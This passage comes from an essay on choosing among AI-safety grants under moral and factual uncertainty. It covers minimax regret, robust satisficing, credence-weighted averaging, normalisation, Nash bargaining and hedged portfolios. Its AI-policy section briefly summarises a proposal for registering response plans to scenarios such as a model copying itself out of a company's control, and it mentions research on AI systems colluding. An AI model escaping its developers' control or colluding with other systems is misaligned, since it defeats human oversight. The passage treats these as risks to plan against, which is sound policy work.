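Dividing by 60 gives k < 2/3 + 4q/3. As q rises from 0 to 0.5, the right-hand side rises from 2/3 to 4/3. Its average is 1, which is halfway along the range of k, so alignment wins in half of all cases.

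Suppose the funder originally planned to give everything to conflict reduction, and she counts that plan as failing whenever alignment has the smaller maximum regret. PRIM starts with a box in which 50% of the cases are failures. Cutting off the highest 5% of values of k removes no failures and raises the density to 52.6%. Cutting off the lowest 5% of values of q raises it to only 50.8%. PRIM therefore cuts k, and keeps doing so as the box shrinks. The table compares three of the resulting boxes with one that uses q alone.

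| Box | Share of all cases | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| k < 2/3 | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| k < 1 | 50% | 92% | 92% |
| k < 4/3 | 67% | 75% | 100% |
| q > 1/4 | 50% | 58% | 58% |

The obvious box to choose is k < 1, which means that conflict reduction is usually the wrong project for anyone who gives the suffering-focused scores less weight than the original table did. The chance of backfire, q, is a much poorer guide. If the funder learned the exact value of k, she would know which project to choose in two-thirds of cases, whatever the value of q. Learning q exactly would never tell her which to choose, because alignment would still win in at least a third of cases and lose in at least a third. Within these ranges, another month of discussing k with her friends could help her more than another study of whether AI systems conspire.

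### Repairing the plan

The funder can now try to repair the plan. Suppose she counts a case as a failure if any friend's regret exceeds 50 points. Conflict reduction alone succeeds in 25% of cases, and alignment alone in 42%. The split that minimised the largest regret in the original table, with 4/9 of the money going to alignment, succeeds in 94%.

It fails only when k is above 1.875, where the suffering-focused friend's scores count almost double. The funder could therefore move about $280,000 of her $10 million from alignment to conflict reduction. The plan would then succeed in 96% of cases. In the rest, the upside-focused friend would lose out because a backfire is very likely. No split succeeds in every case unless she would tolerate a regret of 51.

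The water agency's most effective single fix was to keep checking and adapt its plan. The funder could do the same for q by giving out half the money now, watching whether research on AI bargaining produces systems that collude, and then deciding about the rest. This works much less well for k, because nobody can measure how much suffering matters. She could ask her friends again in a year, and they may have changed their minds, but she would have no independent way to check whether their new views were better.

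### Doing well enough in most cases

The funder is using a rule called robust satisficing when they count the cases in which a plan is tolerable. The rule is to choose the plan that does well enough in as many cases as possible. "Satisficing", a word the economist Herbert Simon made popular, means settling for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Researchers who use robust decision making often recommend this rule, although they present their tools mainly as a way to clarify trade-offs.

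Counting the cases in which a plan succeeds or fails has an obvious appeal over minimax regret, where two or three extreme views can determine the choice. A plan that fails only on one eccentric set of assumptions is marked down very little. Mogensen and Thorstad find a similar appeal when the uncertainty is about facts. If a planner chooses the best plan for a single best-guess set of probabilities, that plan may be disastrous on other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well. Many rival rules also let one or two sets of probabilities determine the decision, even when most of the others favor a different plan.

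However, somebody has to decide how much regret is acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance from the method's founders on how small a "small regret" should be, and presume that decision makers choose for themselves. The choice can change which project looks better. At a limit of 50 points of regret, alignment alone succeeds in 42% of cases and conflict reduction alone in 25%. At 60, each succeeds in half of cases. At 70, conflict reduction succeeds in 75% and alignment in 58%. Splitting the money helps here too, since the 4/9 split succeeds more often than either project alone at all three limits.

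A more serious difficulty is that counting cases looks a lot like assigning probabilities to moral views, even when the person counting refuses to assign any. Alignment had the smaller maximum regret in half of all cases because the funder drew k evenly from 0 to 2. If she had drawn it evenly from 0 to 4, it would have done so in only a quarter.

Mogensen and Thorstad support this point with an argument from Savage, the statistician who formalised minimax regret. A person who assigns probabilities to several rival sets of probabilities can average them into one ordinary set. In the funder's case, averaging the draws gives k = 1 and q = 0.25, which returns her to a single table in which conflict reduction scores 40 on the upside-focused view.

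Mogensen and Thorstad also offer a reply on behalf of robust satisficing. A probability measure covers a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. On some philosophical accounts, the correct response to vague evidence is a whole range of probabilities, none of which is the true one, so counting the members of the range isn't the same as assigning probabilities to them. But the reply doesn't help a planner who counts possible futures, because exactly one future will happen. They think it is much harder in that case to deny that counting implicitly assigns probabilities.

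They set aside disagreement about values to keep their discussion simple, but one can extend the argument to it. If there is a truth about how much suffering matters, only one value of k is correct, and drawing k evenly from 0 to 2 is hard to distinguish from stating a credence. If k only represents a disagreement among the funder's friends, and none of them need be right, counting is more like taking a vote. This defence is more promising, but an even draw from 0 to 2 is a strange way to poll five people. The funder would do better to ask each of them for a value of k.

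### Plans as candidates in an election

Mogensen and Thorstad's best argument for settling for good enough also comes from voting. An older rule, Martin Starr's, counts how often each plan is the best. They compare this to an election in which each voter names one favourite, and point out that the rule is vulnerable to vote-splitting. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer taxes alone, so the mixture wins. If somebody adds a second mixture with slightly larger subsidies, the 60% may divide into two groups of 30%, and taxes alone would win. The funder could make alignment lose in the same way by listing it as two nearly identical programmes.

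Robust satisficing is more like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Anyone who approves of one mixture will probably approve of the other, so adding the second does no harm. This matters because the division of work into "options" is largely arbitrary, and one could divide any research field indefinitely.

But the protection requires a standard of acceptability that doesn't depend on which other options are listed, and regret does. With the original scores and a regret limit of 50, adding the space programme to the list would make conflict reduction unacceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend fixed thresholds, such as a minimum income per head, over the limits on regret that users of the method generally prefer. The method's founders defended regret on the ground that decision makers don't want to look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen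 and Thorstad reply that a runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if we discovered that nobody could have prevented it and there was therefore nothing to regret.

A fixed threshold is harder to use across moral views than across climate models. If the funder required a score of at least 40 on every view, every project would fail when k is 0.3, because the highest score in the suffering-focused column would be 30. That score is low only because she gave the column little weight. The friend who cares only about historic buildings would also veto everything. She could avoid this by asking each friend which projects are acceptable, which requires no common scale. If they all approved of anything better than leaving the money unspent, alignment and conflict reduction would each get approval from all three views in the table, and extinction prevention would get approval from two.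 But a friend who approved of only one project would have more influence on the result than a friend who was easier to please.

Satisficing might also seem to allow a plan that is worse than another in every case, as long as both are good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that a planner can first select the plans that are good enough in most cases, then discard any that another plan beats in every case.

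They don't conclude that the rule is correct. Its record on long-term policy is too short to judge it by results, so its appeal rests on intuition. They think the strongest obstacle is that approval voting may be better than naming one favourite but still worse than another voting method that needs no threshold. The funder can use the simulations without accepting the rule, since she would still learn from them that her choice depends mainly on whether k is above or below 1.

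### Use in AI policy

These methods seem well suited to AI, since forecasting has done little to settle disagreements about it. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, cites a tournament in which skilled forecasters and specialists debated the risk of human extinction from AI. They still disagreed after months of discussion, despite having incentives to persuade each other.

Most researchers who use scenarios in this field have analysed a handful of them by hand. Convergence Analysis says this approach can handle at most about four to six uncertain factors. Hua and Belfield, who studied European competition law, examined their factors one at a time because there were 486 possible combinations. That can miss important interactions. For example, the early arrival of powerful AI might be good if alignment is easy and terrible if alignment is hard. Kilian and colleagues listed 14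 factors with 15,116,544 combinations and used a survey of experts to reduce them to four scenarios, which are only as reliable as the experts' forecasts. With robust decision making, the researchers could have tested a policy on a few thousand of the combinations and built their scenarios around the cases where it failed.

Values get less attention than facts in this work. Convergence Analysis proposes judging strategies by their effect on existential risk, but concedes that this measure is an imperfect guide to their value. The measure leaves out, for instance, the possibility that AI systems will matter morally in their own right, which one of the funder's friends considers the main question.

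RAND researchers have also applied the idea of robustness to AI, using qualitative judgement instead of simulations. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review forecasts of AI that could do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They recommend investments that would be useful whether such AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. They also suggest exploratory modelling as a possible supplement to existing work.

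The recommendations are sensible, but they are robust mainly to uncertainty about AI timelines. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that decisions also depend on values and decline to say whose should prevail, but they treat maintaining America's competitive advantage as a goal for the US government. Someone who thought the race between countries was the main danger would object to that goal on any timeline.

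Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, makes a more direct case for robust decision making. In these policies, AI companies set out which dangerous capabilities would make them add safeguards or hold back a model. Mengesha argues that the policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what everyone would do if it failed. For example, no policy has a clear response to a model that copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself. He proposes a public registry of such scenarios. Companies, cloud providers, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure would file plans stating what would make them act and what they would do. Reviewers would look for gaps and conflicts, and regular exercises would test the plans.

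Like the method, the registry would test plans against many futures. Participants would have to disclose how they would respond to a disaster, but they wouldn't have to agree on how likely it was. Mengesha runs no simulation, however, and his scenarios vary what happens but not how people value it. A registry could vary both. A company and a government might file identical plans for a runaway model, then discover that one would accept almost any loss to shut it down while the other would try to preserve it.

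It is unclear how well such advance commitments would work. Sarma and colleagues want clear triggers for reconsidering policy but are wary of automatic ones. They observe that AI systems have already passed thresholds that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, and that no single milestone dramatically changed policy. Mengesha's partial answer is to make participants post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own triggers were met. Bonds would strengthen the incentive to act, but also the incentive to choose triggers unlikely ever to be met.

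Nobody appears to have published a study that applies the whole cycle to AI safety work, with or without moral weights among the inputs. Advocates have proposed building a shared simulation that policy groups could adapt, and the computing is probably the easy part. The water agency's analysts could build on established software for modelling rivers and reservoirs, but no comparable model connects a million dollars of alignment research to the chance of a catastrophe. If many funders relied on the first such model, they would all repeat its mistakes.

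The funder can still do a rough version with a spreadsheet, as in the example with k and q. She should ask her friends to agree on the ranges before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a friend who wanted to fund conflict reduction could insist that k might be as high as 4.

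## Weighing moral views by credence

The funder has so far avoided saying how likely she thinks each moral view is to be right. MacAskill and colleagues think she should use these probabilities, or credences, much as a forecaster uses the probabilities of rival hypotheses. She would score each option on every view, multiply each score by her credence in that view, and choose the option with the highest total. They call this maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a view is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that view is true.

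If p(v) is her credence in view v, and w(c, v) is the score of option c on that view, the expected choiceworthiness of c is

E(c) = sum over all views v of p(v) × w(c, v).

If she gives each view in the three-option table a credence of one-third, alignment comes first with 76.7, followed by conflict reduction with 73.3 and extinction prevention with 26.7. Minimax regret selected conflict reduction from the same scores. Let s be her credence in the suffering-focused view, with the rest split equally between the other two. Alignment then scores 95 − 55s and conflict reduction scores 60 + 40s, so conflict reduction wins once s passes 35/95, or about 37%. She only needs to know whether her credence is above or below that figure.

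The main advantage of this rule over minimax regret is that it takes into account how plausible each view is. Under minimax regret, the sect that abhors bargaining between machines redirected the whole grant. Here, with a credence of one in a million, its score of −200 lowers the score for conflict reduction by only 0.0002 points. She also doesn't need a cut-off for ignoring implausible views, since a view's influence shrinks gradually as its plausibility falls.

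However, the rule gives her no reason to split the budget. If returns are constant, a mixture of two projects scores somewhere between them, so alignment's 3.3-point lead means it gets all $10 million. If her credence in the suffering-focused view rose from 36% to 38%, all of it would go to conflict reduction instead.

### The case for averaging

Averaging over possible outcomes is the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts, and MacAskill and colleagues see no good reason to treat moral uncertainty differently. The method can apply to moral truths even though they are not matters of chance. The thousandth digit of π is not a matter of chance either, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is a 7.

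They also imagine a woman, Sophie, who is sure that she shouldn't eat a person but unsure whether chickens count as persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty required different rules, she might have to work hard to classify her doubt before deciding whether to eat chicken. The funder could easily have the same trouble classifying doubts about digital minds.

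Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, describes two groups who oppose weighing moral views by credence. Some philosophers think a person's moral beliefs have no bearing on what she ought to do. Tarsney replies that what it is rational for her to do depends on what she believes about the value of her options. Others think she should act on the single view she finds most probable, a rule known as My Favourite Theory.

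My Favourite Theory is simple and requires no comparison between views, but its result depends heavily on how she divides them up. Suppose her credences are 35% in the upside-focused view, 40% in the suffering-focused view and 25% in the present-people view. The rule selects conflict reduction. She then notices that the suffering-focused view has two versions, one on which only suffering matters and one on which great happiness matters a little, and gives each 20%. Both versions rank the three projects identically, but the upside-focused view is now her favourite. Under the rule, everything now goes to extinction prevention, which she thinks has a 40% chance of being harmful.

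Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, propose counting two theories as one only if they could never disagree in a situation the person will face. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this would divide most moral views into a huge number of variants. Someone could have 98% of her credence spread evenly over 98 variants of one view, all recommending the same act, and still have to follow a rival view in which she has only 2% credence.

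She could avoid the counting problem by choosing the option most likely to be right, but that rule doesn't account for how much is at stake. In another of their examples, Susan must divide a medicine between a human and a chimpanzee, and is evenly split on whether the chimpanzee's welfare matters. Giving all of it to either patient has a 50% chance of being right and a 50% chance of being extremely wrong. Dividing it seems sensible, even though it is certain to be slightly wrong, but Susan could never choose it under this rule because it has no chance of being right.

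### Putting the views on one scale

Averaging moral views requires a common unit, and it is often unclear where one could come from. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, considers someone torn between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing the innocent. A weighted average might tell her to kill one person to save seven others but not to save six, and it is hard to see what would make seven the correct threshold.

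Even similar theories can be hard to put on a common scale. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Suppose a drug gives a dying patient nine more years, and a prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. Saving a 16-year-old is worth √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian and 9 to a utilitarian. If we assume that both theories value saving her equally, one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. But saving a 64-year-old is worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian and 9 to the utilitarian. If we assume equal value for that patient instead, one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian units.

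The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst options as equal on every view. If leaving the money unspent counts as an option, the funder's scores range from 0 to 100 on the upside-focused and present-people views, and from −60 to 100 on the suffering-focused view. Equalising the ranges therefore shrinks the suffering-focused scores to five-eighths of their original size.

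MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance of each view's scores (their average squared distance from their mean), to give each view "equal say" for a given credence. A view on which every option is equally good has no influence on the choice, so they measure a view's influence by how far its scores are from being uniform. If each view is a point in a space with one dimension per option, its distance to the nearest uniform set of scores is proportional to the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, so views have equal influence when their variances are equal.

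Equal ranges can give too much influence to a view that sorts nearly everything into two categories. Suppose Sophie has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a utilitarianism whose extremes are saving 10 billion lives and forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family only by lying to him. If the ranges are equal across all conceivable options, lying is as bad on the first view as 10 billion lives of agony are on the second, so she mustn't lie. Equalising the variance would reduce the ban's influence, because its scores are widely spread within their range.

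Both methods can misrepresent views that are clearly comparable. Someone who becomes convinced that animals matter, and not just humans, would naturally conclude that more is at stake than she had thought. But in one example from MacAskill and colleagues, equalising the ranges makes human lives a fifth as valuable as before. They therefore recommend equal variance only where the views cannot be compared.

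Where moral theories share some content, Tarsney would use it to compare them. He describes Clara, who is sure that pleasure matters but unsure whether beauty does. If a unit of pleasure is worth the same on both of her theories, she can count pleasure in full and multiply the value of beauty by her credence that it matters. A theory that values two things can also provide a way to compare two theories that each value only one of them.

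The doctor values both longer lives and less pain, so his view could connect the funder's columns in this way. Suppose the upside-focused friend agrees with him about how good it is to save a patient alive today, and the suffering-focused friend agrees with him about how bad that patient's pain is. Both friends also care about everyone who will ever live. MacAskill and colleagues put the expected number of future people at tens of trillions or more, compared with about 7 billion alive when they wrote. For simplicity, suppose this makes the scores in both friends' columns 1,000 times larger relative to the doctor's.

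The table shows the effect of each method. Conflict reduction has the highest expected choiceworthiness when credence in the suffering-focused view exceeds the value in the third column, assuming the remaining credence is split equally between the other two views.

| Scale | Highest expected choiceworthiness, equal credences | Credence needed for conflict reduction | Smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
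| Original scores | Alignment | 37% | Conflict reduction |
| Equal range | Alignment | 48% | Alignment |
| Equal variance | Alignment | 48% | Alignment |
| Anchored on present people | Conflict reduction | 20% | Conflict reduction |

Minimax regret has the same problem. Halving the suffering-focused column changed its choice earlier, and in the last column its choice again changes with the scale. With equal credences, the two rules disagree on the original scale and agree on the other three, so in this example the funder's choice of scale matters at least as much as her choice of rule.

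Equalising the range or variance also makes the result depend on which options are available, as minimax regret does. If the funder removed the option of leaving the money unspent, which nobody ranks first, the threshold would rise from 48% to about 65% with either method. She could avoid this by equalising over every conceivable option, but she has no way to survey them all. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively accept the dependence on available options as the lesser problem.

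Anchoring has a different drawback, which is that the doctor's view barely affects the result. MacAskill and colleagues accept this kind of swamping. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists could rule that out, it dominated any calculation of whether to go ahead, but this was no reason to think destroying the planet would be less bad. The comparison is persuasive if the doctor and the other friends mean the same thing by the value of a patient's life. Tarsney concedes that two theories can both value pleasure without valuing it equally.

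The funder might try treating the scale as uncertain. MacAskill and colleagues suggest spreading credence over versions of a view that rank everything identically but differ in how much is at stake. Suppose she thinks a suffering-focused point is equally likely to be worth half an upside-focused point or two upside-focused points. On average it is worth 1.25 upside-focused points, and with equal credences in the three views, conflict reduction wins. But she could equally well say that an upside-focused point is worth either two suffering-focused points or half of one, which also averages 1.25. If she scales up the upside-focused and present-people columns accordingly, alignment wins. Her beliefs are the same in both cases, and she has only changed the unit in which she takes the average.

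The funder could avoid this result if there were an absolute scale of choiceworthiness. As Carr explains in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, MacAskill has argued that choiceworthiness, like electric charge, is a real quantity whose unit is a convention. Even if he is right, it is unclear how she could measure choiceworthiness.

### Views that only rank

Carr calls all of this the "easy problem" and is fairly optimistic about solving it. Her hard problem concerns theories that only rank options, since a ranking can't be averaged with a set of scores. Kant's ethics may be an example. On MacAskill and colleagues' reading, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone, but it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger.

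MacAskill and colleagues borrow a solution from voting, the Borda rule. On each view, an option gets one point for every option ranked below it, and those points are weighted by the credence in that view. If all three of the funder's friends could only rank the projects, and she gave them equal credence, alignment would win with 4 points, against 3 for conflict reduction and 2 for extinction prevention. To combine rankings with scores, they suggest giving the Borda points and the scores equal variance.

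Carr objects that this invents information that the theories do not contain. She also doubts that anyone should believe a theory that only ranks options. It would be absurd for a theory to rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but have no way to represent the bombing as much worse than the other two. She thinks it more plausible that some theories support only rough comparisons, which she represents with ranges. Chile's latitude, for example, is 17 to 56 degrees south, and no single figure would be more accurate. Similarly, the lawyer might put the value of a project between 20 and 80 without believing that it has a precise value.

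But averaging two such views raises a new difficulty, because nothing in either theory determines which of its acceptable sets of scores to pair with which of the other's. In Carr's example, each of two equally likely theories has two acceptable sets of scores for acts A and B. Under one way of pairing the sets, A averages 4.5 to B's 1 in the first pair and 0 to B's 2 in the second, so either act could be best. Under the other, A averages 2.5 in one pair and 2 in the other, while B averages 1.5 in both, so A is always best. Allowing every pairing avoids an arbitrary choice, but it can hide that one theory definitely values an outcome more than another does. For theories that only rank options, Carr expects the resulting rules to exclude little more than options that are worse on some view and better on none.

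Tarsney thinks that even if some moral views can't be compared, we can still average those that can. He suggests weighing views within groups that share enough content, then using another procedure between the groups. The funder could average the views of the friends who disagree mainly about which outcomes are good, and use another method to account for the lawyer's objection to imposing risks without consent.

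### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

The sect had almost no influence on the average because its scores were modest. If its members scored conflict reduction at −200 billion instead of −200, a one-in-a-million credence in their view would subtract 200,000 points from the average and determine the grant decision, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

Infinite stakes create a further problem for averaging moral views by credence. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism, on which lying would do 9.99 units of good, and has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying. If breaking the ban is infinitely bad, the average value of lying is negative infinity, even if his credence in the ban is only one in a billion. But Doug should also have some credence in a view on which letting the ten die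 is infinitely bad. Once every option has some chance of being infinitely right and some of being infinitely wrong, the averages are undefined and the rule can't be used to choose between them.

Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem, suggested that we might accept the fanatical conclusion. This is at least coherent when the stakes are finite, but it doesn't work when the averages are undefined. He also suggested that it is irrational to give such theories more than an infinitesimal credence. MacAskill and colleagues think this is overconfident, because serious philosophers have defended absolute prohibitions, and with a credence of zero, no evidence could ever change one's mind.

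Another reply is to limit how good or bad anything can be. This keeps the averages finite, but it can make the value of an act depend on irrelevant facts about the distant past. It can also produce bizarre advice when the total is close to the limit. And the limit helps only if it is low enough, since −200 billion is already finite.

MacAskill and colleagues' main response is that fanaticism also arises from uncertainty about facts. For example, someone might give a tiny credence to an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers. MacAskill and colleagues expect that whatever solves the problem for factual uncertainty will also solve it for moral uncertainty. This is a good defence of treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike, but no solution exists yet, and the funder has to make her grants in the meantime.

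Normalisation offers more immediate help. If an absolute ban only ranks acts, the Borda rule keeps the ban's influence finite. Equalising variance across views would reduce the sect's influence to roughly its one-in-a-million credence, however large the numbers its members wrote down. But it would also reduce the influence of the upside-focused friend, who thinks that trillions of lives are at stake, and she could fairly complain that the funder was treating the size of the future as an exaggeration.

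## Giving each moral view a share of the decision

Averaging the views by credence sent the funder's whole budget to one project, but many donors would rather divide the money. If the funder is 40% confident in one view and 60% confident in another, she could spend 40% of her budget according to the first and 60% according to the second.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, call this idea proportionality. They imagine a donor who can't decide between deworming pills for distant children and soup kitchens near her home. They think she should fund both, in proportion to her confidence in the moral theory behind each. Large donors already do something similar, called worldview diversification. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz have promised to give away billions of dollars, apparently in this way. In *Our giving*, their foundation, Good Ventures,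 lists the causes it funds, which range from proven health programmes in poor countries to bets on new technology. Yet Kaczmarek and colleagues found that no existing theory of moral uncertainty supported the practice.

This approach has some clear advantages. The funder needn't compare the size of scores on different views, since each friend only has to name a favourite project. Dividing a view into two versions changed the result under My Favourite Theory, but it makes no difference under this approach if both versions favour the same project. Fanatical views also have little power. The sect that abhors bargaining between machines, with its one-in-a-million credence, would control $10 of the $10 million, even if its members thought the stakes were a billion times higher.

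### When separate spending goes wrong

Some choices can't be divided among moral views in proportion to one's confidence in each. Someone who is 10% confident that she should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers must either push him or not.

Even when a donor can divide her resources, doing so may be a mistake. In one of Kaczmarek and colleagues' examples, floodwater threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and there is only time to block one shaft properly with bricks. On one moral view, all the animals count equally, so it is best to save the canaries. On a second view, a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe, so it is best to save the giraffes. Sharing the bricks between the shafts would kill every animal. Leaving both shafts alone would save 6 giraffes and 12 canaries, which is worth 18 on the first view, where the best option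 is worth 20, and 9 on the second, where the best option is worth 10.

A donor can waste money in the same way. Suppose she is equally torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is bad. If she gives half her savings to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, the two gifts cancel out. Malaria nets are good on both theories, though not the best option on either. Kaczmarek and colleagues score each theory's preferred programme at 10, the opposing programme at −10 and the nets at 3. Splitting the money between the two programmes scores 0 on both theories, while giving it all to the nets scores 3 on both.

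The funder's three-option table contains a milder version of this problem. Suppose she splits the budget equally among the three friends who have columns in the table. The upside-focused friend funds extinction prevention, the suffering-focused friend funds conflict reduction, and the doctor, who holds the present-people view, funds alignment. The first row below shows the result, and the other rows show alternatives.

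| Division of the budget | Upside-focused | Suffering-focused | Present-people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each friend funds a favourite | 83.3 | 26.7 | 66.7 |
| 80% alignment, 20% conflict reduction | 84 | 52 | 92 |
| All alignment | 90 | 40 | 100 |
| Smallest maximum regret (44% alignment, 56% conflict reduction) | 73.3 | 73.3 | 77.8 |

On all three views, an 80/20 split between alignment and conflict reduction is better than separate spending. This is mainly because extinction prevention does so much harm on the suffering-focused view, while the upside-focused friend likes alignment almost as much as extinction prevention. If the friends could talk before spending anything, they would have no reason to settle for the first row.

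The upside-focused friend would not accept the last row, however. The split that minimises the largest regret would leave her with 73.3 points, and she could get 83.3 by keeping her third of the money and letting the others spend theirs as they liked.

### Striking a bargain

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that a morally uncertain person should act as if her moral theories had representatives in a marketplace. Each representative owns a share of her resources proportional to her credence in that theory. Representatives can spend their shares as they please or make contracts that benefit both sides. If no such contract is possible, the result is proportional division.

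Several contracts may be better than separate spending, so the theory needs a way to choose between them. Kaczmarek and colleagues use a solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. For each possible agreement, the funder works out how much each party would gain compared with the fallback, which is what happens if the talks fail. She then multiplies the gains together and chooses the agreement with the largest product. In symbols, if w(c, v) is the score of option c on view v and f is the fallback, she maximises

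(w(c, 1) − w(f, 1)) × (w(c, 2) − w(f, 2)) × …

with one bracket for each view, and considers only agreements on which nobody loses. Multiplying favours equal gains. If two parties could each gain 4 points, the product is 16, whereas gains of 2 and 6 give only 12.

Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- Rescaling one party's scores doesn't change the result.
- No available alternative is better for somebody and worse for nobody.
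- Parties in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing an option that would have lost anyway makes no difference.

With separate spending as the fallback, the 80/20 split gives the three friends gains of 0.7, 25.3 and 25.3 points, with a product of about 430. Spending everything on alignment gives them gains of 6.7, 13.3 and 33.3, with a product of about 2,960, and no other division has a higher product. The bargaining result is therefore to put all the money into one project, even though the funder initially wanted to share it out.

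Averaging also selected alignment when she gave the three views equal credence, but that result depended on the scale. Multiplying gains avoids this problem, because halving the suffering-focused column halves every product and the same agreement still comes first. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a survey of rules for combining moral views, suggests that multiplying gains brings back the problem of comparing theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues say it does not, and they are right for this kind of rescaling.

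Agreements like this one may be rare in practice. Rethink Priorities distinguishes compromises, in which two parties pool their money on a second choice, from trades, in which each gives up something the other dislikes. A compromise generally needs a project that each side considers at least half as good as its favourite. Alignment falls short of that on the suffering-focused view, scoring 40 against 100 for conflict reduction. The suffering-focused friend agrees to it because the deal also stops the upside-focused friend from spending $3.3 million on something harmful. The deal is therefore partly a trade, and trades need much less common ground.

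Wagers may be more common than either. A friend who expects AI to advance rapidly might take a larger share of the money now and promise to repay the others if it doesn't. A friend who mainly fears the worst outcomes might give up part of her share now in return for extra money later if those outcomes begin to look likely. Such deals are hard to enforce, since circumstances may have changed by the time someone has to pay.

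### Threats, vetoes and the fallback

The choice of fallback greatly affects the split. If the money stays in the bank when the friends fail to agree, gains are measured from zero, and Nash's rule gives about 54% to alignment and 46% to conflict reduction. That raises the suffering-focused score from 40 to 68. Friends who really owned their shares would spend them separately if talks failed, so proportional division would be a natural fallback for them. But the funder owns all the money, and no fact determines what would happen if bargaining between her moral theories failed. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had earlier explored a bargaining approach, accept this and think the task is simply to find a fallback that makes the whole method give satisfactory answers.

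Proportional division also rewards friends whose favourite projects hurt the others. Suppose extinction prevention weren't on the list. The upside-focused friend would fund alignment with her third, as the doctor does, and separate spending would give the suffering-focused friend 60 points. No deal could then make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. With extinction prevention on the list, the suffering-focused friend ends up with 40 points. She loses 20 points because somebody could have funded extinction prevention, even though it receives no money. Nash's fourth condition doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when the fallback stays the same.

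Bluffing becomes possible when the moral views belong to two friends rather than to one person weighing both. The upside-focused friend could exaggerate how much she wants whatever the suffering-focused friend hates most, then demand a better deal for giving it up.

Small minorities can also cause problems. Suppose another one-in-a-million sect has a mild religious objection to alignment research. Separate spending gives alignment a third of the budget, so if everyone has to consent, the sect will refuse any deal that gives it more. Given the table's numbers, no deal that gives alignment a third or less benefits the other three. A sect with $10 can therefore force everyone back to separate spending. The natural remedy is to let the others make a contract without the sect, as traders in a real market would.

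The formula also gives every view's gain equal weight once the fallback is set. If the funder splits the suffering-focused view into two identical halves, the suffering-focused gain appears twice in the product, and conflict reduction's share rises from zero to about 5%. Raising each gain to the power of the credence in that view would fix this.

Another difficulty is that the friend who loves historic buildings would own a share of the AI budget, although he hardly cares how it is spent. It would make more sense for him to trade his share for more influence over a later decision about buildings. Kaczmarek and colleagues agree that views should probably have priority in choices where they have more at stake. They call the general difficulty the problem of small worlds and consider it the main challenge for bargaining approaches. A funder who makes grants for many years can reduce the problem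 by treating them as one long negotiation, but she would have to guess which decisions lie ahead.

### Hedged portfolios

A funder who distrusts bargaining might prefer the simpler goal of doing some good on every moral view. *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* points out that a mixture of projects can achieve this even when each project is harmful on some view.

Suppose alignment and conflict reduction were unavailable. The funder could support extinction prevention, which scores 100, −60 and 40 in the table, or a campaign to limit how many digital minds companies may create. Suppose the campaign scores −30 on the upside-focused view, 90 on the suffering-focused view and 10 on the present-people view. Each project does harm according to one of the three views. An even split between them scores 35, 15 and 25, so all three friends would prefer it to leaving the money in the bank.

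A commenter on the post objected that hedging is unnecessary if the scores can be added up. If a portfolio's total is positive, at least one project in it must have a positive total, and the funder could support that project alone. The reply was that a morally uncertain funder may not know how to add the scores. The campaign is harmful overall if upside-focused points are worth ten times as much as suffering-focused ones, and extinction prevention is harmful overall if the reverse is true. The even split beats doing nothing under these and any other positive weights.

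The even split is better than doing nothing, but that is a low standard. If alignment were available again, it would score higher than the even split on all three views. *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* presents the search for such portfolios as a preference, not a requirement of rationality. It also predicts that hedging would move some money from extinction prevention to animals and s-risks, since extinction prevention affects both, possibly for the worse.

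How the funder should divide her money depends on whose portfolio she is balancing. If other donors already spend heavily on preventing extinction, she might balance the combined portfolio better by giving everything to conflict reduction. The post raises this possibility but expresses doubt that there is any fundamental reason to hedge across a loosely defined community of donors.

### A parliament in software

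Rethink Priorities has built a program called the Moral Parliament Tool that applies several of these rules to the same choice. The user assigns delegates to different worldviews in proportion to her credence in each, and the program divides a budget among charitable projects.

It describes a worldview by how much weight it gives, from 0 to 1, to various features under five headings:

- which creatures matter
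- whether they exist now or will exist later
- whether preventing harm matters more than creating benefits
- what makes a life or a society go well
- how much risk is acceptable

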